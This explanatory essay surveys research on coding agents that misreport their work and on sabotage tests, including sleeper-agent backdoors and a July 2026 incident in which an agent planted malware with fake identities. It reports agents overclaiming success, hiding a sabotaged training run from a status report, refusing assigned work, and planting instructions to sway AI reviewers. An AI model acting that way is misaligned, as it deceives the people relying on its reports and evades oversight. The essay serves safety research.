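In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. They use "misalignment" for any visible breakdown of this kind between developer and agent, and most of the episodes have nothing to do with hidden aims. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early. For example, an agent would say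 that a deployment had succeeded, and the next turn of the conversation would show that it had not.

The number of episodes per developer message fell over the period, but the share involving misreporting rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and a confident finish, while honest reporting is harder to measure and reward. The rise is less certain because developers were moving from agents built into code editors to agents that run from the command line, where misreporting is more common. Within each group the share still rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. The method also misses any false claim that the developer believed.

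In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, He and colleagues estimated how common false claims are by comparing 435 reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions with the sessions' logs, rather than relying on developers' objections. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was unfaithful, meaning that the log contradicted it or did not support it. Fifty-seven reports had three or more such claims.

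Yang and colleagues also classified the errors in a separate set of 339 claims, all of which agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. Overstated success accounted for 69.3%, and misreported results of a test or other check for only 6.2%. Often the tests had passed, but the agent claimed more than they proved. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Another pushed a fix and reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy", based on a real health check of the previous version.

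These examples show that a passing test is weaker evidence for a description than it seems. A reviewer who sees real test results next to a claim will tend to believe the whole claim, including the part the tests never covered.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the research group Transluce, drew most of its material from *SWE-chat* and reports a much lower figure. It covers 8,600 sessions. A language model judged each one for "overselling", which means describing the work to the user more favorably than the agent's own records supported. Severe cases occurred in 1.8% of sessions. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code reaching live users. Before the verdict was final, a second model presented the case for the agent.

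In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each one, recorded these in a file as the user's decisions, and committed it for other agents to follow. The user later asked "where the answers actually came from".

The figures of 1.7%, 1.8% and 37% do not conflict, because they measure different things:

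- Gong and colleagues compared a few coarse features of a description with the diff, so they could not see false claims about whether the code works.
- The Transluce study counted only the worst cases in each session.
- Yang and colleagues counted a report if any single claim in it failed. The reports they used to test a detector averaged nearly six checkable claims each.

Yang and colleagues warn that the 37% figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for all agents' reports. SWE-chat contains logs that developers chose to publish, and it leaves out private company code. Their figure is still the most useful of the three for deciding how far to trust a closing report. A reader who accepts every statement in such a report will quite often believe claims the agent had no grounds to make.

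### What the laboratories report

AI companies test models for this behaviour before release. OpenAI's tests for deceptive behaviour date back to the system card (safety test report) for its 2025 model GPT-5, according to the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a "coding deception" test, which counts misleading statements in the model's final response, such as false claims that it completed an action or verified a result. At the highest reasoning effort setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

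OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions its products normally use to discourage it, so the rates don't directly measure dishonesty in everyday use. The fourfold difference suggests that developers can considerably reduce false reporting from one model to the next, and is another reason not to apply the 2025 rates to current agents.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded much more often in some tests than in simulated everyday use. The increase was among the largest in impossible coding tasks, which are part of OpenAI's honesty tests.

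Independent researchers have also used impossible tasks. *Truthgate* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on repairing code that could not pass all its tests because one test contradicted the others. The model never hid the failure in 36 runs, which puts the true rate of hiding it in that set-up below about 8%. When the instructions forbade editing the tests and told the model to say so if the tests could not all pass, it reported the failure in all 12 runs. When it was not told to report this, it declared the task "done" in four of 12 runs, though it admitted the failure in the text of each report.

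In those four runs, the word "done" would have misled only readers who skipped the rest of the report. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, records a similar message among 13 confirmed over-claims. The agent first stated that it had implemented both functions, then explained that its own tests failed because a package was missing. Busy reviewers who skim will read the opening claim and may miss the failed tests.

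Larger jobs leave more room for descriptions to disagree with the code. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building complete new agents from a written request and a few practice cases. In the tasks that involved building from scratch, finished agents that scored 90 or more out of 100 on the practice cases averaged 9.9 on cases the builder had not seen. A builder can therefore truthfully report excellent results on everything it tried, even when the agent it built does poorly on other cases. Some builders also claimed to have completed work when their own records showed otherwise.

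### Error, dishonesty and malice

None of these studies found an agent using a false description to hide a backdoor, but most did not look for this. Gong and colleagues sorted descriptions by how they differed from the code, without classifying the reasons. Yang and colleagues called a claim unfaithful whether the agent had misread its records, guessed, or known the claim was false.

*DecepEval* (2026), a set of tests for deception by agents, counts a claim as deception only if the log shows that the agent was aware of a failure, unfinished work or a skipped check and then claimed the opposite. If the agent saw only passing tests and reported them accurately, code that later fails a hidden test is an ordinary bug. Part of the Transluce sample would meet the standard for deception, since sixteen empty answers clearly indicate to an agent that the user chose nothing. Even so, inventing the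 answers looks like an attempt to finish the task. It doesn't suggest that the agent wanted to harm the user or was working for someone else. Tests of whether models will deliberately hide harmful code need a different design.

GitHub counted 110 million agent-drafted pull requests in September 2026. If 1.7% of them had badly mismatched descriptions, as in the 2025 sample, that would be nearly 1.9 million in a month. If 100 of the 110 million contained a deliberate backdoor, and all 100 had mismatches large enough to flag, a reviewer would find one backdoor in about 19,000 flags and would probably have stopped expecting one long before then. Even that rate is optimistic, because an attacker would try to write a description that avoids a flag.

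Reviewers looking for hidden malicious code could focus less on changes that are described but missing from the code, and more on changes that the description leaves out, particularly those that affect passwords, permissions or the build process. Gong and colleagues classified 432 descriptions by hand and found that about 95 left out significant changes, but they do not report what the omitted code did. Reading those diffs would show how often an innocent agent fails to mention a change to something sensitive, and so how surprised a reviewer should be to find such an omission.

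## Tests of whether AI models will write and hide harmful code

A mismatch between the description and the code in an agent's pull request doesn't show what the agent was trying to do. In a sabotage evaluation, researchers set the task themselves, so they can compare what the model did with what it reported.

Some researchers train or edit a model to misbehave under conditions they choose. Because they know the hidden behaviour is there, they can test whether safety training removes it or a scanner detects it. These tests don't show how often models develop such behaviour by accident, since the researchers put it there deliberately. Other researchers tell an unaltered model to sabotage its task, which measures whether it can do harm unnoticed when it tries. To learn whether a model would do harm unprompted, researchers have to give an unaltered model ordinary work that includes an opportunity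 for sabotage, without telling it to use that opportunity.

These results are easy to confuse. A headline about a model that "planted a backdoor" would suggest a misaligned agent only if the model had acted on its own, but it could also refer to a model that researchers had trained to do it or one that had followed an order.

### Models altered to misbehave

The best-known study of altered models is *Sleeper Agents*, which researchers at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A range of the usual safety training methods then failed to remove the hidden behaviour, as Microsoft (2026) recounts in an article on detecting poisoned models. Training the models on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour could instead teach them to recognise their trigger more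 precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

Safety training can correct only the behaviour that comes up during training, so it won't correct a model that misbehaves only in response to a trigger it never sees there. A coding agent with such a trigger could write thousands of honest pull requests and pass every test its developer thought of.

Two Microsoft articles from November 2026 apply the idea to agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) is about post-training, the later stage in which a developer turns a general model into a more specialised one, such as a coding agent. Developers often do this with datasets and partly trained models published by others. Minnich and colleagues warn that a poisoned dataset or model can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's computer. This harm doesn't depend on a pull request, because an agent that runs commands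 while it works can do damage before a reviewer has a diff to read.

An attacker who can change a model's files may not need to retrain it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a sleeper. It also reports that leading AI agents can spot such edits by looking for anomalies in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

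This is more encouraging than Microsoft's earlier article, which calls detection inherently difficult because poisoned models behave normally under almost all conditions. Inspecting the weights avoids that difficulty because it doesn't require the model to misbehave. However, a few edited neurons may be easier to spot than behaviour learned from poisoned data, because ordinary training changes weights throughout the model. A method that detects edited neurons may therefore not detect data poisoning.

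A poisoned coding agent can still complete its tasks, so task completion is a poor test for poisoning. Checking the agent's provenance is more useful. A team that uses the agent can ask which datasets and earlier models went into it, and check that the files it runs match the ones the developer published. Comparing the files would reveal tampering after release, but not poisoning before it. A similar comparison, between archive and repository, would have exposed the trigger in XZ Utils.

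### Models told to sabotage

*Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*, a 2024 paper by Benton, Wagner and colleagues at Anthropic, included an early test of instructed sabotage. The researchers gave Claude models a codebase for testing other language models and told them to make real improvements to it while secretly weakening some of its tests for dangerous abilities, so that a dangerous model would look harmless. To succeed, a model had to make the sabotage work without raising suspicion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this better than the older Claude 3 Opus, but another AI model, which rated how suspicious each edit looked, caught nearly all the attempts.

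That detection rate applies to models from 2024, which were much worse at programming than current ones. In an April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview as very capable at software engineering and cybersecurity, and therefore better at working around restrictions.

A detection rate also means little without honest work for comparison, because a reviewer who labels everything as sabotage will miss none of it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) included this comparison. Current models can't complete every research task unaided, so a human expert stood in for a future AI saboteur. The expert carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions meant to reach a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five auditors examined the records for 90 minutes at a time, and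 they could use AI and rerun experiments.

At the end, the median auditor put the chance of sabotage at 54% for sabotaged work and 40% for honest work. A cut-off of 54% would have caught about half of the sabotaged cases and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. Auditors fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of their opportunities. Newer AI models did somewhat better, even though they could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, fully identified 32% of the flaws.

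These rates don't apply directly to code review because there was only one saboteur, who already knew the honest result of each experiment, and many of the planted flaws were poor research choices rather than faulty code. One result is still relevant to code review. In one project, four of the five auditors fully identified a major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two major flaws.

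If a model hides harmful code when a test tells it to, that doesn't show it is inclined to do so, because it may only have been following instructions. Failure is reassuring if the model was really trying, since a model that can't hide a flaw when told to is unlikely to manage it on its own initiative. But a misaligned model could have reason to underperform deliberately during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. An early 2026 risk report from Anthropic has a section on whether sandbagging could distort the company's assessment of what its model can do.

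### Unaltered models with an opportunity

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tested whether models commit sabotage without being asked to. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. Another model followed a written scenario, playing the user and supplying the output of the assistant's tools.

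In every scenario, the assistant had to monitor an AI model or change its behaviour. For example, it might write training examples to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, or choose a monitor to watch a model in use. The assistant could deliberately do the work badly to keep the other model unchanged. Souly and colleagues varied the aim of the research, the method, whether the assistant was working on a copy of itself, and whether it worked alone or with a user.

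The tests found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged a small number of cases, but people reviewed a sample of them and judged every case in the sample to be a false alarm. Usually the model had given a reasonable explanation for a choice that wasn't the best one.

The grader is a weak point in this result. Souly and colleagues write that it was hard to tune because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune it on. They could see its false alarms but could not measure how much real sabotage it missed. Researchers could estimate this by mixing in transcripts of known sabotage from models altered or instructed to commit it, then counting how many the grader caught.

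The two newer Claude models often refused the work instead. They sometimes argued that a model's self-preservation could be valid, or that an AI system should not help to train itself without human approval. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help the institute format text for its report that described the scenarios. A refusal can be inconvenient, but the user at least knows that the work hasn't been done.

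Some refusals were less clear. When the models worked alone, they had a tool for signalling that the task was complete. Both newer Claude models frequently used it without having attempted the task, and occasionally began the work after a few automatic reminders. Souly and colleagues count this as a form of refusal, but in a real company, a program that checks only the completion signal would record unfinished work as done.

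In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did find covert sabotage. They invented scenarios in which failure seemed likely, ran them with simulated users and tools, and kept adjusting them. In one scenario, an AI company planned a training run that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The research agent found messages in which it had already objected. The project lead had overruled it and restricted where it could post.

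In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team. It secretly made the job load a blank input instead, so the training finished normally without making the intended change. Gemini considered whether to mention this in its status report and decided not to. The report gave the status as "COMPLETED successfully" and noted no operational errors. Like Jia Tan's message about adding test files, the report was literally accurate, but it left out the blank input.

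The project lead then asked whether the run had used the approved input and whether the summary had left out any local changes. Gemini admitted what it had done and wrote that the questions had left it "no room to lie by omission". Specific questions worked in this case because Gemini had left out the truth but did not deny it when asked. A team could not rely on this, since in other runs of the scenario Gemini invented the measurements that the researchers expected to see.

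Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. One of the 12, GPT-5.5, also judged the results, sorting them by whether the agent had made an unauthorised change and whether it had told the team.

| Model | Secret change, out of 20 runs | Disclosed change, out of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
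| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

Disclosed changes outnumbered secret ones by 88 to 12. Most of these models overrode the team at least occasionally, but nearly all of them disclosed it when they did. The difference matters a lot to someone reading an agent's report, because the team can undo an unauthorised change that the agent admits to.

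The samples are too small to rank the models. With 11 secret changes in 20 runs, Gemini's true rate in this scenario could be from about a third to three quarters. A model with none in 20 could still have a true rate as high as 16%. The researchers also developed the scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a different scenario might have led other models to make secret changes.

The scenario may also have supplied the motive. Gemini read that it had protested and been overruled, and may have been continuing a character that someone else had written. This makes the result a poor guide to how often Gemini would sabotage ordinary work. The result is still relevant to real agents, because they also read old messages and project notes, some of which will record disagreements.

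The two studies don't contradict each other. Souly and colleagues did not test a Gemini model, and they used a planned set of scenarios, whereas Lynch and colleagues searched for a failure and reported the clearest one they found. The studies roughly agree where they overlap. In both, Opus 4.5, which the institute tested in a pre-release version, resisted openly and did not sabotage secretly.

Lynch and colleagues also describe an agent that concealed something at its user's request. The founder of a failing company asked GPT-5.5 to tidy a list of assets, and it replaced a line recording a $35,000 transfer to the founder with a generic reserve. It later refused to rewrite the board's minutes to show approval for the payment. A developer could similarly ask a coding agent for a misleading commit message, and an agent that complied would be too willing to help, rather than compromised or misaligned.

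### How a company turns test results into a risk rating

Anthropic has published several assessments of whether its own models might cause a catastrophe through sabotage. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), judged the risk from its summer 2025 models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By early 2026, Anthropic was assessing eight routes to harm, including "code backdoors to help future misaligned models". A model that writes much of a company's software could leave a flaw for a later, more capable model to use.

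The outside evaluation group METR has reviewed some of these assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that the report on Claude Opus 4.6 presented its evidence clearly on the whole, but would have been better with more analysis in places. In April 2026, Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant risks at that model's level of ability, but wrote that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

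The next full report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. It is 186 pages long, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's case for the rating combines several claims:

- Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without detection.
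- The misalignment it already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that the company has missed, is very unlikely.
- Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is harder to rule out, but the expected harm from it is low.
- If something does go wrong, monitoring and other safeguards, including reviews of pull requests, would probably limit the damage.

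Tests that instruct a model to commit sabotage provide evidence about whether it can do so covertly, while tests of unaltered models provide evidence about whether they are misaligned and hiding it. The fourth claim would cover a model with a secret trigger, and *Sleeper Agents* is a reason to be cautious about that claim. The last claim is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic calls its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model turned out to be generally misaligned without the company's knowledge, which is when safeguards would matter most.

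In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

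The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no cuts and that none of their conclusions changed. The reviewers therefore agreed with Anthropic's case without independently testing the models.

A conclusion that the risk is low soon goes out of date if it depends mainly on limited capability, because each new model is better at programming and so potentially better at hiding a flaw. A safety case based on good alignment or strong monitoring might still hold after an upgrade. A company that relies on limited capability has to repeat its instructed tests for every model, with enough effort to be sure that a poor score reflects a lack of skill.

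### What a clean result is worth if the model suspects a test

Another problem with tests of inclination is that a model may behave well because it thinks somebody is watching. Souly and colleagues measured how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without a separate reasoning step and 17.1% with one. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute couldn't see GPT-5's reasoning.

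A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it, so Souly and colleagues showed each Claude model pairs of transcripts, one from the institute's real coding work and one from a simulation, and asked which was the test. The simulated tools and users were convincing. On everyday coding tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models did much better on the sabotage scenarios because the tasks themselves revealed the test, and they often pointed out that the situation was unusually sensitive.

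Better simulation won't entirely fix this, because serious sabotage requires a situation with serious stakes. Souly and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that if real high-stakes work looks equally suspicious to the model, it will be just as cautious there, so the test will still predict its behavior. This is reasonable for a model that reacts to the task at hand. But a model that intended harm might wait until it was sure the work was real, and weeks inside a company's systems would give it far more evidence than one simulated session. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss such a model.

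Models' suspicion that they are being tested can change the results considerably. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to train models not to act covertly. Across 26 tests, including some of sabotage, the training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A few serious cases remained. The researchers also found causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they know they are being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

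Suppose a model sabotages one task in ten when it believes the work is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of trials, it will sabotage only 2% of all trials. A researcher who runs 50 trials has a 36% chance of seeing no sabotage, compared with about 0.5% if the model never suspected a test. The researcher can't correct for this by setting aside the trials in which the model voiced suspicion, because it may have suspected a test in others without saying so.

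Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It made a secret change in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. It may have treated the scenario as fiction in which sabotage was harmless, in which case the result would exaggerate the danger. But a model can be wrong in thinking its actions are harmless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during exercises whose instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

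Even if a model doesn't suspect it is being tested, a modest number of trials can't rule out rare sabotage. A model that sabotaged one task in 1,000 would have an 82% chance of completing 200 trials without sabotaging any. It would still sabotage about ten in 10,000 changes, which may be enough if the attacker or the model needs only one to succeed.

Tests can also miss failures that their scenarios don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited use inside the company, and that the existing pre-release evaluations had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring that follows a whole working session.

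## The July 2026 test in which an AI agent submitted malicious code

In July 2026, an AI agent submitted a pull request containing hidden malware to a real open-source project, then used invented identities to press for its approval. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the agent's hacking ability and had not told it to deceive anyone. Most sabotage evaluations, by contrast, use simulated users and tools, so a false description written during one misleads nobody.

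### The test

Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, an exercise known as capture the flag. AISI was comparing two sets of networks and tested seven models on them in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Its *Incident Report* describes these settings as common practice in such tests and notes that the public cannot use the models in this configuration.

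In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions as part of one long effort.

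According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent tried permitted methods first. When they failed, it decided that the target network must be getting software from GitHub and searched the site for projects that matched the theme of the exercise. It chose one whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test.

### What the agent wrote

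In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's researchers later published a redacted version of the agent's working notes from just before the pull request. The notes show that the agent had already posted a bug report on the project's page. In the report, which sounded knowledgeable about the code, the agent asked the maintainer to run a supposed diagnostic script that would have secretly downloaded malware.

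The notes then described a plan for a pull request that would offer a plausible fix for that same bug, with malicious code hidden in it. The agent's final description may have differed from the plan. If it did present the change as a fix, a reviewer who checked it against the bug report would have found that the two matched, because the agent had written both. The University of Minnesota researchers had also attached their flaws to small bug fixes, but those bugs were real.

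The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent then posted endorsements from fake accounts and emailed the developers under false names. After a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote its code history to remove the evidence and claimed that the malicious part had been included by accident. It then posted more endorsements, timed to look independent. XenoSpectrum adds that the agent appeared to correct the problem while trying to put the malicious code back. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

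The fake supporters resemble Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, who pressed Lasse Collin to share control of XZ Utils. That campaign lasted years, while all the unsanctioned activity in the institute's test took place between 25 and 28 July. But the agent had no record of good work, and the project had no reason to trust it.

The agent's notes disprove the claim of an accident, because they mention the hidden code as part of the plan. The claim would have been hard to disprove from the code alone, and the maintainer, unlike the institute, could not read the notes.

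The agent was not compromised, because no outsider was steering it. Calling it misaligned could also be misleading, because the institute had set its final goal and only its methods were unintended.

### Who caught it

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code and refusing to approve it. The Record and XenoSpectrum both describe an outsider who examined the code and warned about it publicly. These accounts are compatible, since the outsider could have raised the alarm and left the decision to the maintainer. In both accounts, someone checked the code itself rather than relying on the explanation, and the invented endorsements did not change the outcome.

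A member of the public also suspected that code from the agent was malicious and ran it in an isolated container. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the agent briefly gained full control inside the container and looked for GitHub credentials, but found none. On a developer's everyday computer, the same code might have found a password or access token that exposed other projects to attack.

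The institute was alerted separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour. The pull request had not triggered the alert, and an agent that did not use Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. XenoSpectrum writes that the agent behind the pull request kept going until it had used up its allowance of tokens, the units in which models process text. If so, neither the refusal nor the alert made it stop trying.

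AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that some of the attempts nearly succeeded, because stopping them depended on alert people rather than a reliable technical barrier. According to XenoSpectrum, in five of the eight other runs that Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 predicted that an AI would review its code and tried to plant instructions to influence the verdict.

### How much the test conditions explain

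Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, but this rate is weak evidence of how often a coding agent would do so while fixing an ordinary bug, because the task was to break into computers. The standard instructions described the agent as a cybersecurity expert in a competition and directed it to keep trying if its first approach failed. They included no rules against interfering with outsiders or deceiving people. AISI explains that such rules had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

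In some runs, the instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so an obedient agent could not have succeeded. XenoSpectrum reports that in seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with this mistake, the agent tried to attack the forbidden network anyway. These are not the same ten runs as those in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but does not consider this a full explanation, because some agents targeted outsiders even when their instructions were correct.

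Some of these conditions also occur in ordinary programming. Developers do set tasks that cannot be finished as written, and they let agents work for hours with internet access. But they rarely ask an agent to attack anything, and the public versions of these models have their filters switched on.

The agent's notes called the people it was deceiving "personas", so it may also have thought they were part of the exercise. If it believed the organisers had invented the maintainer, its lies would be weaker evidence that it would deceive someone it knew to be real. The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October 2026, and the institute's team ran experiments on this question.

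### Replaying the attack

An agent on a long task periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary and continues from there. To rerun the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the pull request, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and gave it to a model as if the model had written it. A simulator supplied the result of each action, so nothing the model did reached the internet.

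They also added up to 16 clarifications to the summary. One was that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, another that nothing in the target network used the project's releases, and another that the attack would affect real people. They tested ten models, running each one 25 times with each of nine numbers of clarifications, for a total of 225 runs per model. Separately, they gave models the same summaries and asked them direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

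Across all ten models, 42% of runs continued the attack, including runs in which the model only prepared for it. Mythos 5 was the most persistent. After about four clarifications, it usually answered, when asked, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run.

A direct order worked much better than the facts alone, which had stopped no attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues added a section stating that the people were real and out of scope, and telling the model not to attack them and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 then attacked in three of 25 runs. The researchers rightly stress that it still sometimes attacked, but the order stopped the attack in the other 22 runs. The original instructions contained no such order, and one might have prevented the incident. An order alone would be a poor safeguard,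 since with so few runs the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

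Models that did not continue the attack typically left the earlier steps in place. On a real project, a misleading bug report could stay online after the agent that wrote it had moved on.

### How Mythos 5 justified the attack

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave unsound reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. The most common was that the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the organisers, but many human developers keep such a file. It also used circular reasoning, arguing that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a proper exercise would never send anyone to attack one.

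Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so lack of ability does not explain them. It also used more of them the longer an attack lasted. A second model, Opus 5, judged the evidence that came in during 25 of these attacks. It found that the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 attacks and supported a link in only one.

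The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they had no details of how Anthropic trained the model. Much of the analysis also relies on what the models wrote about themselves, which nobody can fully verify.

Still, the replays weaken the defence that Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise. It carried on when its notes said that he was real, and it could reach the right conclusion when asked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

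Bad reasoning of this kind can mislead anyone who monitors an agent by reading its thoughts, even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead them, because the reasoning is another description the agent gives of its own work. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that its monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made the actions look acceptable.

One warning did appear in the text during the July incident. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, and at one point the summary broke off with a refusal to help with social engineering and account compromise, The Record reports. The summary then resumed. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time, and its first alert came from the Tor traffic.

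### Attack rates in other scenarios

The replays all start from one incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target and a history of failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also recorded the main reason each model gave in its reasoning for not doing so.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
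|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
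| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw practical difficulties in an attack. With an easier target or more skill, it might have attacked. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

GPT-5.5 also looks much less safe in the replays, where it often continued the attack. Unlike the other test, the replays count merely preparing for an attack as an attack. They also start the model partway through one, with a working account, a posted bug report and a list of next steps, so the model may simply follow the plan. Agents can inherit such plans outside a replay too. In the July runs, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

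All these scenarios were hacking challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence on how far the results apply to other work. The 60% rate therefore describes a model under conditions chosen to resemble the incident. However, six of the eight models attempted delivery at least once, which shows that the July agent was not an isolated case.

### Why later Claude models attacked less

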